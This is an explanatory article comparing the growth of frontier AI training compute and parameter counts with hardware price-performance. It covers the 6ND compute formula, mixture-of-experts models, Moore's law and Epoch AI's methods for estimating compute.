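# The growth of frontier AI models compared with hardware progress, and what it costs in compute and understanding

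## What model scale, compute and hardware progress mean

A frontier AI model is one that, at its release, is among the most capable models or among those trained with the most computation. The two groups overlap but aren't identical, and writers often don't specify which one they mean. Since 2020 the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while the computing speed that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by about half each year since 2023. Developers have made up the difference with more chips, money and electricity, and longer training runs. It is unclear how long they can keep doing so, or whether anyone can explain how the resulting models reach their answers. Both questions depend on quantities that are easy to confuse, such as an amount of computation and a computing speed, or the size of a model and the computation it performs.

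### Parameters, tokens, training and inference

Frontier models are neural networks, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Each of these strengths is a number called a parameter. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

Language models read and write tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, so a text has more tokens than words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The ratio varies with the language and the rules for splitting words.

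During training, the model predicts the next token of a text, an algorithm measures the error, and every parameter involved shifts slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a shorter stage of refinement follows. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. The parameters stay fixed during inference, but every answer requires further computation.

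No engineer picks the values of a model's parameters. Bengio and colleagues describe the patterns inside a network as features that the model learns from its data and that nobody codes by hand. Understanding why a model gave a particular answer means identifying which features, and which steps between them, produced it, well enough to predict how the answer would change if one of them changed. Someone with every parameter can recompute the answer exactly, but that doesn't explain it, because the parameters are billions of unlabelled numbers.

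### Counting the arithmetic

Computation is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Our World in Data's *artificial intelligence training computation* (2025) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store real numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. Many papers write "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the rate. Some measure the amount in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second completes in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

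For language models a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (those the model uses to process one token), and D is the number of training tokens. In GPT-3, every parameter is active.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token in training. Almost all of the work in a network consists of multiplying an incoming number by a parameter and adding the product to a running sum, so the forward pass, in which the model produces its guess, takes two operations per parameter per token. The backward pass then works out the corrections. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains that this requires two calculations for each layer: how the error depends on the layer's own parameters, and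 how it depends on the numbers received from the previous layer, which is needed to work out that layer's corrections. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four, for a total of six. Changing the parameters adds little computation, because developers usually do it once for a large batch of examples.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), gives 3.14 × 10²³ because it uses the more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters. That is 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so a machine sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second would have needed almost ten years.

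Training compute figures exclude inference, which needs only the forward pass, or 2N operations per token. For GPT-3, this is 350 billion FLOP for each input or output token. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on (900 billion for GPT-3), inference has used as much computation as training did.

Many developers publish neither N nor D. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the other way to calculate C, which is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, the peak FLOP/s of each chip, and the share of that peak the run achieved. This share, the utilisation rate, is typically 30 to 50 percent in large training runs, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. OpenAI trained one image model for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. With an assumed utilisation of 30 percent, Epoch AI estimates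 that the run took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the utilisation rate is often a guess.

### Mixture of experts

In a dense model such as GPT-3, every parameter takes part in processing every token, so a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the arithmetic per token. A mixture of experts breaks this link. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built a layer out of many sub-networks, the experts, plus a small gating network that chooses between them. For each token the gating network scores all the experts, keeps the few with the highest scores and sets the weight of the others to zero. The output of the layer is the weighted sum

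$$y = \sum_{i} G(x)_i \, E_i(x)$$

where x is the input, E_i(x) the output of expert i, and G(x)_i the weight that the gating network gives it. Where the weight is zero, the computer can skip the expert entirely.

Leaving aside the input and output layers, one of Shazeer and colleagues' language models had 4.3 billion parameters but needed only 8.9 million multiply-and-add steps per word. It predicted text slightly better than the best earlier model on the same benchmark, which had 151 million parameters and used all of them every time. The new model therefore had 28 times the parameters but did 6 percent of the arithmetic. However, the gating network tends to keep choosing the same few experts, which then get more training and are chosen even more often, so the team had to add a penalty for uneven use.

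Memory doesn't shrink in the same way. The gating network makes its choice only when a token arrives, and the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to be at hand. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, is a convenient example: it sends each token through two of eight experts in every layer. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, it must hold all 47 billion parameters in memory although it computes with only 13 billion per token. The two totals fix the split. Going from two experts to eight adds 34 billion parameters, so each expert accounts for about 5.7 billion and the shared parts for about 1.7 billion. (The guide's own breakdown puts 5 billion in the shared parts and 5.25 billion in each expert, which would make 15.5 billion active, so it can't be quite right.)

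Recent models have a much higher ratio of total to active parameters. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. In each layer, a token passes through one expert that every token uses and six of 384 others. The model trained on 33 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using total instead of active parameters in the formula would make the figure 33 times too high. Parameter counts alone are a bad guide to training compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 and uses fewer than a third as many per token, but its training took about 31 times the computation because it trained on 110 times as many tokens.

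The formula underestimates the compute needed for long texts because it leaves out most of the computation in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. That computation grows with the length of the text. In the dense design that Kaplan and colleagues analysed, the omitted part is roughly n/12d of the part the formula counts, where n is the number of tokens the model handles at once and d is the width of its layers (how many numbers represent each token). For GPT-3 and its contemporaries this was usually under 10 percent, and OpenAI ignored it. For a dense model as wide as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with d = 7,168, it would be about 5 percent at 4,096 tokens but about twelve times the counted part at a million.

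DeepSeek redesigned attention for this reason. It estimates that, at a context length of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per token that its predecessor DeepSeek-V3.2 needs, even though V3.2 has fewer active parameters (37 billion). DeepSeek began training on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and increased the length to a million in stages, so 6ND is probably still a fair first estimate for the training run, though it can be far off for inference on very long texts.

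### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

Moore's law, the best-known rule of hardware progress, covers less than many people assume. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components, such as transistors, a manufacturer should put on a chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, until too many chips come out defective. The number that gave the lowest cost per component was about 50 at the time and had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction, he slowed the forecast in 1975 to a doubling every two years. Most people now mean this second version.

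Moore's law describes how many transistors fit on a chip at an economical price. It makes no claim about speed, although WikiChip, a reference site on chips, notes that people often read one into it. This is understandable, since for decades chips got faster as they gained transistors. Moore remarked that smaller structures can run faster at the same power per unit of area, and in 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM turned this into a design rule, now called Dennard scaling. If every length in a transistor and its voltage are reduced by a factor k, the transistor switches k times as fast and draws 1/k² of the power. Since k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, the chip gives off no more heat than before.

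In the mid-2000s, manufacturers became unable to lower the voltage in step with the dimensions of transistors, because at very low voltages a transistor never quite switches off and the current that leaks through it turns into heat. Transistors kept shrinking, but packing more of them into the same area and running them faster now made the chip hotter, so clock speeds levelled off. Designers used the additional transistors to build more units that work in parallel. This suits neural networks, whose arithmetic splits easily into parallel parts, but power has constrained chip design ever since.

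### Four measures of a chip

With transistor counts and speed no longer moving together, "hardware progress" can mean at least four things.

Speed per chip is the peak FLOP/s in the manufacturer's specifications. It depends on the number format, because a chip handles 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones. Some of the growth in peak speed therefore comes from using less precise arithmetic. Epoch AI counts all operations equally when it measures training compute, whatever the number format.

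Price-performance, or speed per dollar, is that speed divided by the purchase price, ideally adjusted for inflation. It is measured in FLOP/s per dollar, which differs from FLOP per dollar, the total computation a dollar buys. That total also depends on how many years the chip runs and how heavily its owner uses it.

Speed per watt is energy efficiency. A watt is one joule per second, so FLOP/s per watt equals FLOP per joule. It determines how much electricity a given training run takes at a given utilisation.

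Memory has a capacity (how many parameters fit on the chip) and a bandwidth (how quickly they reach the calculating units). Epoch AI observes that memory access has improved more slowly than processing speed, which is one reason utilisation stays far below 100 percent. A mixture of experts needs especially large amounts of memory relative to its computation, because it stores many parameters that any one token doesn't use.

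A new chip that is twice as fast as the old one, but costs twice as much and uses twice the power, is progress by the first of these measures but not by the second or third. Price-performance matters most directly for the growth of training compute, because the earlier speed-times-time calculation can start from money: training compute equals the money spent on chips, times FLOP/s per dollar, times utilisation, times the length of the run in seconds. If price-performance grows more slowly than training compute, at least one of the other terms has to grow too.

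### From yearly growth to doubling times

Some sources state a trend as growth per year and others as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, it doubles after

$$T = \frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln g} \text{ months}$$

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 5 times a year means a doubling every 5.2 months, and growth of 1.49 times a year a doubling about every 21 months. The formula also makes it possible to compare claims in other forms. Epoch AI, in a study of graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, cites Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, for a 25-fold improvement every five years. The fifth root of 25 is 1.90, so Huang's claim amounts to a doubling about every 13 months.

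| Growth per year | Example | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41× | Moore's law, 1975 version | 24 months | 80 months |
| 1.49× | Price-performance of AI chips since 2023 | 21 months | 69 months |
| 1.90× | Huang's claim | 13 months | 43 months |
| 2× | Moore's law, 1965 version | 12 months | 40 months |
| 5× | Training compute of the largest models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 17 months |

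Differences in the yearly growth factor compound. Over five years, growth of 5 times a year multiplies a quantity by 3,125, while growth of 1.49 times a year multiplies it by about 7. Errors in the estimated growth factor change the doubling time more when growth is slow. Raising g from 4.5 to 5.5 shortens the doubling time from 5.5 to 4.9 months, but raising it from 1.4 to 1.6 shortens it from about 25 to 18 months. Two studies of chip prices can therefore report very different doubling times even when their estimates of yearly growth are fairly close.

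## Records of training runs and the growth of training compute

Estimates of how fast training compute grows have varied widely. In 2018, OpenAI found that it was doubling every 3.4 months. In 2022, a larger study found that the compute of the biggest models was doubling only about every ten months. The current estimate is a doubling every 5.2 months. The estimates differ mostly because researchers sampled different models over different years, and the current estimate also depends on those choices.

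### The estimates of 2018 and 2022

OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" covers 15 systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to work out how much. Training compute grew 300,000-fold in about five years, or roughly ten times a year. OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found that compute doubled about every two years before 2012, though it aimed only for the right order of magnitude in those earlier estimates.

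The fast growth in training compute ended soon after AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept growing tenfold a year, GPT-3 would have used nearly 400 times as much in May 2020 as AlphaGo Zero did in October 2017. Alex Lyzhov calculated in 2021 that GPT-3 had used about 1.5 times as much.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had to learn from data, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and have some mark of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations. The team used its own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards, which hadn't had time to collect citations. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and every 5.6 months after that. From late 2015 the team also saw a separate group of very large systems, starting with AlphaGo. These used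 around 100 times as much compute as the rest, but their compute doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's period, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. For December 2017 to February 2022 they found 4.5 months. The doubling time for the two periods together was 5.7 months, longer than for either alone, because the fitted trend drops between them. The line for the first period ends at 10²¹ FLOP because a few huge game-playing systems pull it up (without the very large systems it ends at 10²⁰). The line for the second period starts in the same month at 5 × 10¹⁹. This drop makes a single line through both periods less steep, and OpenAI's sample stopped just before it.

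Sevilla and colleagues preferred to treat the very large systems as a separate trend, driven by companies' sudden willingness to spend, but said they weren't confident in the distinction. They picked out these systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. Moving the threshold changed the doubling time only from about 10 to 12 months. The small sample of 16 systems is a bigger problem, because it gave a 95 percent interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months.

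### Fitting the line

All these studies fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

$$\log_{10} C = a + bt$$

Here t is the release date in years and 10ᵇ is the growth per year, so a slope of 0.7 means growth of 5 times per year. Researchers usually get a confidence interval by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample at random from their list of models, allowing repeats, fit the line again, and do this a thousand times. The 90 percent interval is the range that contains the middle 90 percent of the slopes. It shows how much the result depends on which models were in the sample, but it doesn't account for errors that many of the estimates share.

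Growth estimates can depend on the rule for choosing models more than their intervals suggest. In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for models released since 2010, compared with 98 in 2022. It replaced the earlier threshold for very large systems with a running top 10, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest to date when it came out, even if larger models later overtook it. On the same data, the old rule gave growth of 3.7 times a year and the new one gave 5.3, with an interval of 4.9 to 5.7. The length of the list made little difference, as every length from 5 to 20 gave between 5.15 and 5.44.

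Outliers also affect the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI found that growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018, so it fitted two lines that meet at a bend. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than other systems of 2017, which makes the line steeper before the bend and flatter after it. Estimated growth since the bend is 3.3 times a year with them and 4.2 times without them. Epoch AI prefers to leave them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data, which was unusual at the time.

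The training compute of language models started low and grew faster, at 9.5 times a year from mid-2017 to May 2024. Much of this growth was catching up with the largest systems of other kinds. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to 5.0 times a year (interval 3.1 to 7.3) in mid-2020, around the time of GPT-3.

Epoch AI checked its growth rates by extrapolating from GPT-3 to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Growth of 4 times a year gives 10²⁵ FLOP and growth of 5 times gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵, is between the two. This is a weak test because the data used to calculate the growth rates included GPT-4. Data from before GPT-3 gave growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models, and extrapolating at those rates would have put GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

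Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020.

| Analysis | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known, compute-heavy systems | 2012–2017 | about 10× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
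| Sevilla and colleagues | Very large systems only | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Running top 10, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Running top 10 of language models | 2020–2024 | 5.0× | 5.2 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

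In a September 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times a year for this trend. Over five years, that is growth of about 1,000 times at the lower end and nearly 7,800 times at the upper end.

Epoch AI also reports that the trend in training compute among the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5 times a year, that increase takes 5.7 years, so the fitted line probably ends around late 2025. If it ran to November 2026, the increase would be over 50,000-fold. The record for a single model has risen less. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is growth of 4.2 times a year. GPT-3 presumably used much more compute than the typical top-five model of its day, which would help explain the smaller increase.

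### How a model gets its number

Epoch AI's database grew out of the dataset that Sevilla and colleagues built. Staff follow news, benchmarks and developers' announcements, and an automated search looks for new models every week. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if, for example, it has over 5,000 citations, cost over a million dollars to train, has over a million monthly users or was the best at a recognised task. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, and only 215 models date from before 2010. Epoch AI's *Records* lists 3,731 models and gives training compute for 1,429 of them (38 percent). It defines frontier models as the top five at release, while Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) uses the top ten. This difference may confuse readers, but it has little effect on the estimated growth rate.

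Sometimes the developer publishes a model's training compute, as Inflection did for Inflection-2 (10²⁵ FLOP). Otherwise Epoch AI estimates it by counting operations or from the chips used and their running time. Meta published enough about Llama 2-70B, its 2023 language model, to do both. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training took 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, which each have a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 40 percent, this comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The two estimates differ by 9 percent and would match at a utilisation of 43.5 percent.

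OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's parameter count or the number of tokens it was trained on, so Epoch AI based its estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the hardware used and the length of the training run. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, cites leaked data for a run of 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 A100 chips. At 30 to 50 percent utilisation, that gives 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This range is quite narrow, so the main uncertainty is whether the leak is accurate.

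For Mistral Large, Epoch AI divided the cost of training by a cloud company's hourly price for renting a chip. This gave the number of chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation was the same as for any other hardware estimate. Other cases need more guesswork. Inflection wrote that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10²⁵ because the model outperformed Inflection-2 and so had probably used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 had.

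When a developer publishes almost nothing about a model's training, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute that matches the unknown model's score and takes the median over all benchmarks. To test the method, it hid the compute of known models one at a time and estimated it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2. Developers keep finding ways to get better scores from the same compute, so the method tends to overestimate the compute of newer models. Epoch AI therefore compares a model only with others that are about as efficient. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before they answer, because their scores also depend on the compute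 they use at inference.

Each record has a confidence label based on the least certain of its compute, parameter and data values. Epoch AI intends the labels as 90 percent intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within 10, and "Speculative" within about 31. If compute grows 5 times a year, a factor of 3 is eight months of progress and a factor of 31 is more than two years. Whether a single closed model lies above or below the trend line therefore means little.

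Random errors largely cancel out in a regression with many models, but errors in the same direction don't. Estimates based on benchmark scores or leaks are concentrated among recent closed models. Suppose compute appears to have grown 10,000-fold in 5.7 years, but the figures for the latest models are all three times too high. Actual growth would then be about 4.1 times a year instead of 5.

### The missing models of 2026

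By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It rated nine of the estimates as high-precision and took only one, for Inflection-2, directly from the developer. Eight models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no compute estimate. Epoch included them because they performed well and their developers had enough chips for training runs of that size.

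Epoch AI's largest published estimate of training compute is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4. Epoch AI warns that this estimate is based mostly on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Transformer reports that some people credit xAI with a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a claim it calls dubious, while other estimates are closer to 10²⁶. The Grok 4 estimate could therefore be several times too high or too low.

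Epoch AI's summary from September 2026 still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. The summary may be partly out of date, since it gives the largest known data centre as equivalent to 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while the trends page from November lists one equivalent to 1.5 million. Still, there appears to be no comparable public estimate for any closed model from 2026. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that he expected no run to reach even 10²⁷ FLOP in pre-training, the long first stage, before 2027. Either growth has slowed since mid-2025 or developers have trained much larger models that outsiders can't measure. There isn't enough public data to tell which, so for 2026 the figure of 5 times a year is closer to an extrapolation than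 a measurement.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's models show another way the trend can mislead. Each earlier GPT model had used far more training compute than the one before. GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's decision to use a smaller model and focus on post-training, the refinement that follows pre-training.

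Transformer gives two reasons for this choice. Post-training for reasoning had become a much cheaper way to improve a model, at least for a time, and OpenAI lacked the chips for another big increase in training compute. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months, while the company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. Waiting for new data centres would have delayed GPT-5 by perhaps a year. These reasons are temporary, so Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again.

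The size of the drop is unclear because OpenAI has published no figure for either model. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comes from benchmark scores and may be too low. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying the team was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to spread training over several clusters of chips. If he meant ten times the compute of GPT-4, the total would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about three times the estimate.

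GPT-5 may not have slowed the measured trend. If it wasn't among the five largest models at its release, the fit excludes it, and the line continues through Grok 3 and Grok 4. The trend can therefore keep rising at 5 times a year even while a leading developer reduces its training compute. Models at the frontier of training compute also aren't always clearly ahead in capability. Transformer notes that people didn't judge Grok 4 to be markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, although both were smaller.

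### Compute outside the database

Outsiders cannot count models that a company trains but never announces. Sevilla and colleagues listed such models as a possible reason for the apparent slowdown among the largest systems after 2015. The top-five rule makes this problem worse because, if the largest model is missing from the list, a smaller one takes its place and the fitted line comes out too low.

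The compute used in post-training is hard to estimate even for well-known models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Each attempt takes about 2N operations per token, even if the model learns nothing from it. The usual formula leaves these operations out, and outsiders rarely know how many attempts there were. Epoch AI's figures for training compute are supposed to include all stages, but it has a separate figure for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, for only 260 models, although it lists 709 as built on an earlier one.

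AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute to generate its own training data, so Epoch AI excluded it from the trend. That exclusion will become harder to defend if reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of the compute for language models.

The database covers only the final training run. Developers first train many smaller models to compare designs and settings, and papers seldom report how much compute these used. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an analysis from March 2026 which found that final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending. Since September 2026, Epoch AI has tracked the wider total separately in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates all the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. A developer that doubles its experiments but keeps its largest run the same size uses far more compute without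 changing the trend in training compute.

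## Published and inferred parameter counts

Parameter counts haven't grown as steadily as training compute. Between 2018 and early 2023 they grew about 15,000-fold. By the end of 2024 they had probably fallen by a factor of ten at the leading developers, and since then they have climbed past the old peak. The evidence is firm only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders infer them, and estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of six.

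### The rise to GPT-4 and the reversal

GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018. Two years later GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. Google's PaLM reached 540 billion in 2022, all of them used for every token. OpenAI has not published a parameter count for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, but Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, gives 1.8 trillion.

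Parameter counts grew tenfold in the two years and nine months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. At that pace, models would have had nearly 8 trillion parameters by December 2024, but Erdil estimated that month that GPT-4o had around 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. Both numbers are inferences, but the open-weight models of the time support them. The best two, Mistral Large 2 with 123 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, both outperformed the original GPT-4 on benchmarks overall.

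### Why models shrank

Part of the explanation is that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most additional compute should go into model size, and that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, each roughly as C^0.5. With ten times the compute, the first rule calls for 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens, while the second calls for 3.2 times as many of each.

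DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. It was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3, and that ratio of 20 became a common rule of thumb. Erdil points out that a correction like this happens only once, so it can't keep making models smaller.

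The cost of inference pushed in the same direction. The Chinchilla rule minimises training compute, but a developer also pays to run the model. If users send it and receive from it T tokens over its lifetime, the total is

$$C_{\text{life}} \approx 6ND + 2NT$$

Suppose a developer halves a model's parameter count, N, and can make up for it by training on 3D tokens instead of D. Training then takes 9ND operations instead of 6ND, but each token at inference takes N instead of 2N. The smaller model uses less compute in total once it has processed more than 3D tokens at inference. Erdil thinks this trade became attractive because demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 far exceeded what developers had planned for. He gives the example of Meta's Llama 2-70B and Llama 3-70B, which are the same size. Meta trained the first on 2 trillion tokens and the second on about 15 trillion, or more than 200 per parameter,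 so training compute rose more than sevenfold.

Reasoning models strengthened the incentive to keep models small. If a model writes ten hidden tokens for every token the user sees, its speed and cost per token matter much more. Developers also began spending compute on generating training text, which raises the compute used per training token without adding parameters.

Distillation made the smaller models better than their size suggests. In the simplest version, a developer has a large trained model write a high-quality dataset, then trains a small model on it. More complex versions also use the large model's internal activity or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both probably distilled from larger models. If so, a company may never sell the largest model it has trained.

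Mixture of experts lowers the number of active parameters without lowering the total. It let developers run a large model with less compute per token, which is mostly how large total parameter counts came back.

### The return of very large models

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) puts GShard, a sparse Google model from 2020, at more than 600 billion parameters. In 2025, developers began releasing sparse models of that size and larger that competed with the best closed ones. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that its model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that training took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, though the model has more than half of GPT-4's reported parameters.

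Developers can also raise the total parameter count without changing the active count. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a Korean team increased the number of experts available in each layer from 192 to 256 while keeping the active parameters at 33 billion. Based on the dimensions in the report, the added experts account for roughly 170 billion of the model's 688 billion parameters.

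| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 0.117 billion | all |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | all |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | all |
| GPT-4 (unconfirmed) | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | not published |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | all |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

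Kimi K3 came out on July 27, 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active parameters. In its announcement, Moonshot AI calls it the first open model of that size and says Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months.

Each token in Kimi K3 passes through 16 of 896 experts, plus two that every token uses. Before the weights came out, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, estimated 50 billion active parameters, less than half the actual 104 billion. The estimate is exactly 16/896 of the 2.8 trillion total, so it probably left out everything that doesn't belong to the 896 experts. The total exceeds the active count by 2,696 billion parameters, which belong to the 880 experts a token doesn't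 use. That is about 3.1 billion per expert across all layers, so the 16 chosen experts have about 49 billion parameters and the parts that every token uses have about 55 billion.

There is little public information about the size of closed models beyond what executives say. Elon Musk told an investment conference in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 are based on a model with 3 trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. He didn't say how many are active, and xAI hasn't released the weights of any of the three for others to check. If his numbers are right, Grok 3, released in February 2025, has more parameters than GPT-4.

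These figures also bear on two forecasts that Erdil made in December 2024. He gave an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60 percent chance that frontier models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that. He based the second forecast on customers' budgets. He calculated that a model with 100 trillion parameters could run on 2024 hardware, but at about $3,000 per million output tokens, and he expected models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reason for longer to be better value. Kimi K3 and Musk's figure for Grok 5 both fall within that range. The first forecast is hard to score while three of the main developers don't publish their parameter counts.

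### Inferring size from speed and price

To produce a token, a chip has to read the active parameters from its memory. A smaller model can therefore answer faster, and it occupies the hardware for less time, which allows a lower price. In late 2024 OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.

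Erdil compared these numbers with Epoch AI's model of the speed and cost of running GPT-4, and hypothetical smaller versions of it, on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. Allowing for some profit, he estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters. He warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two.

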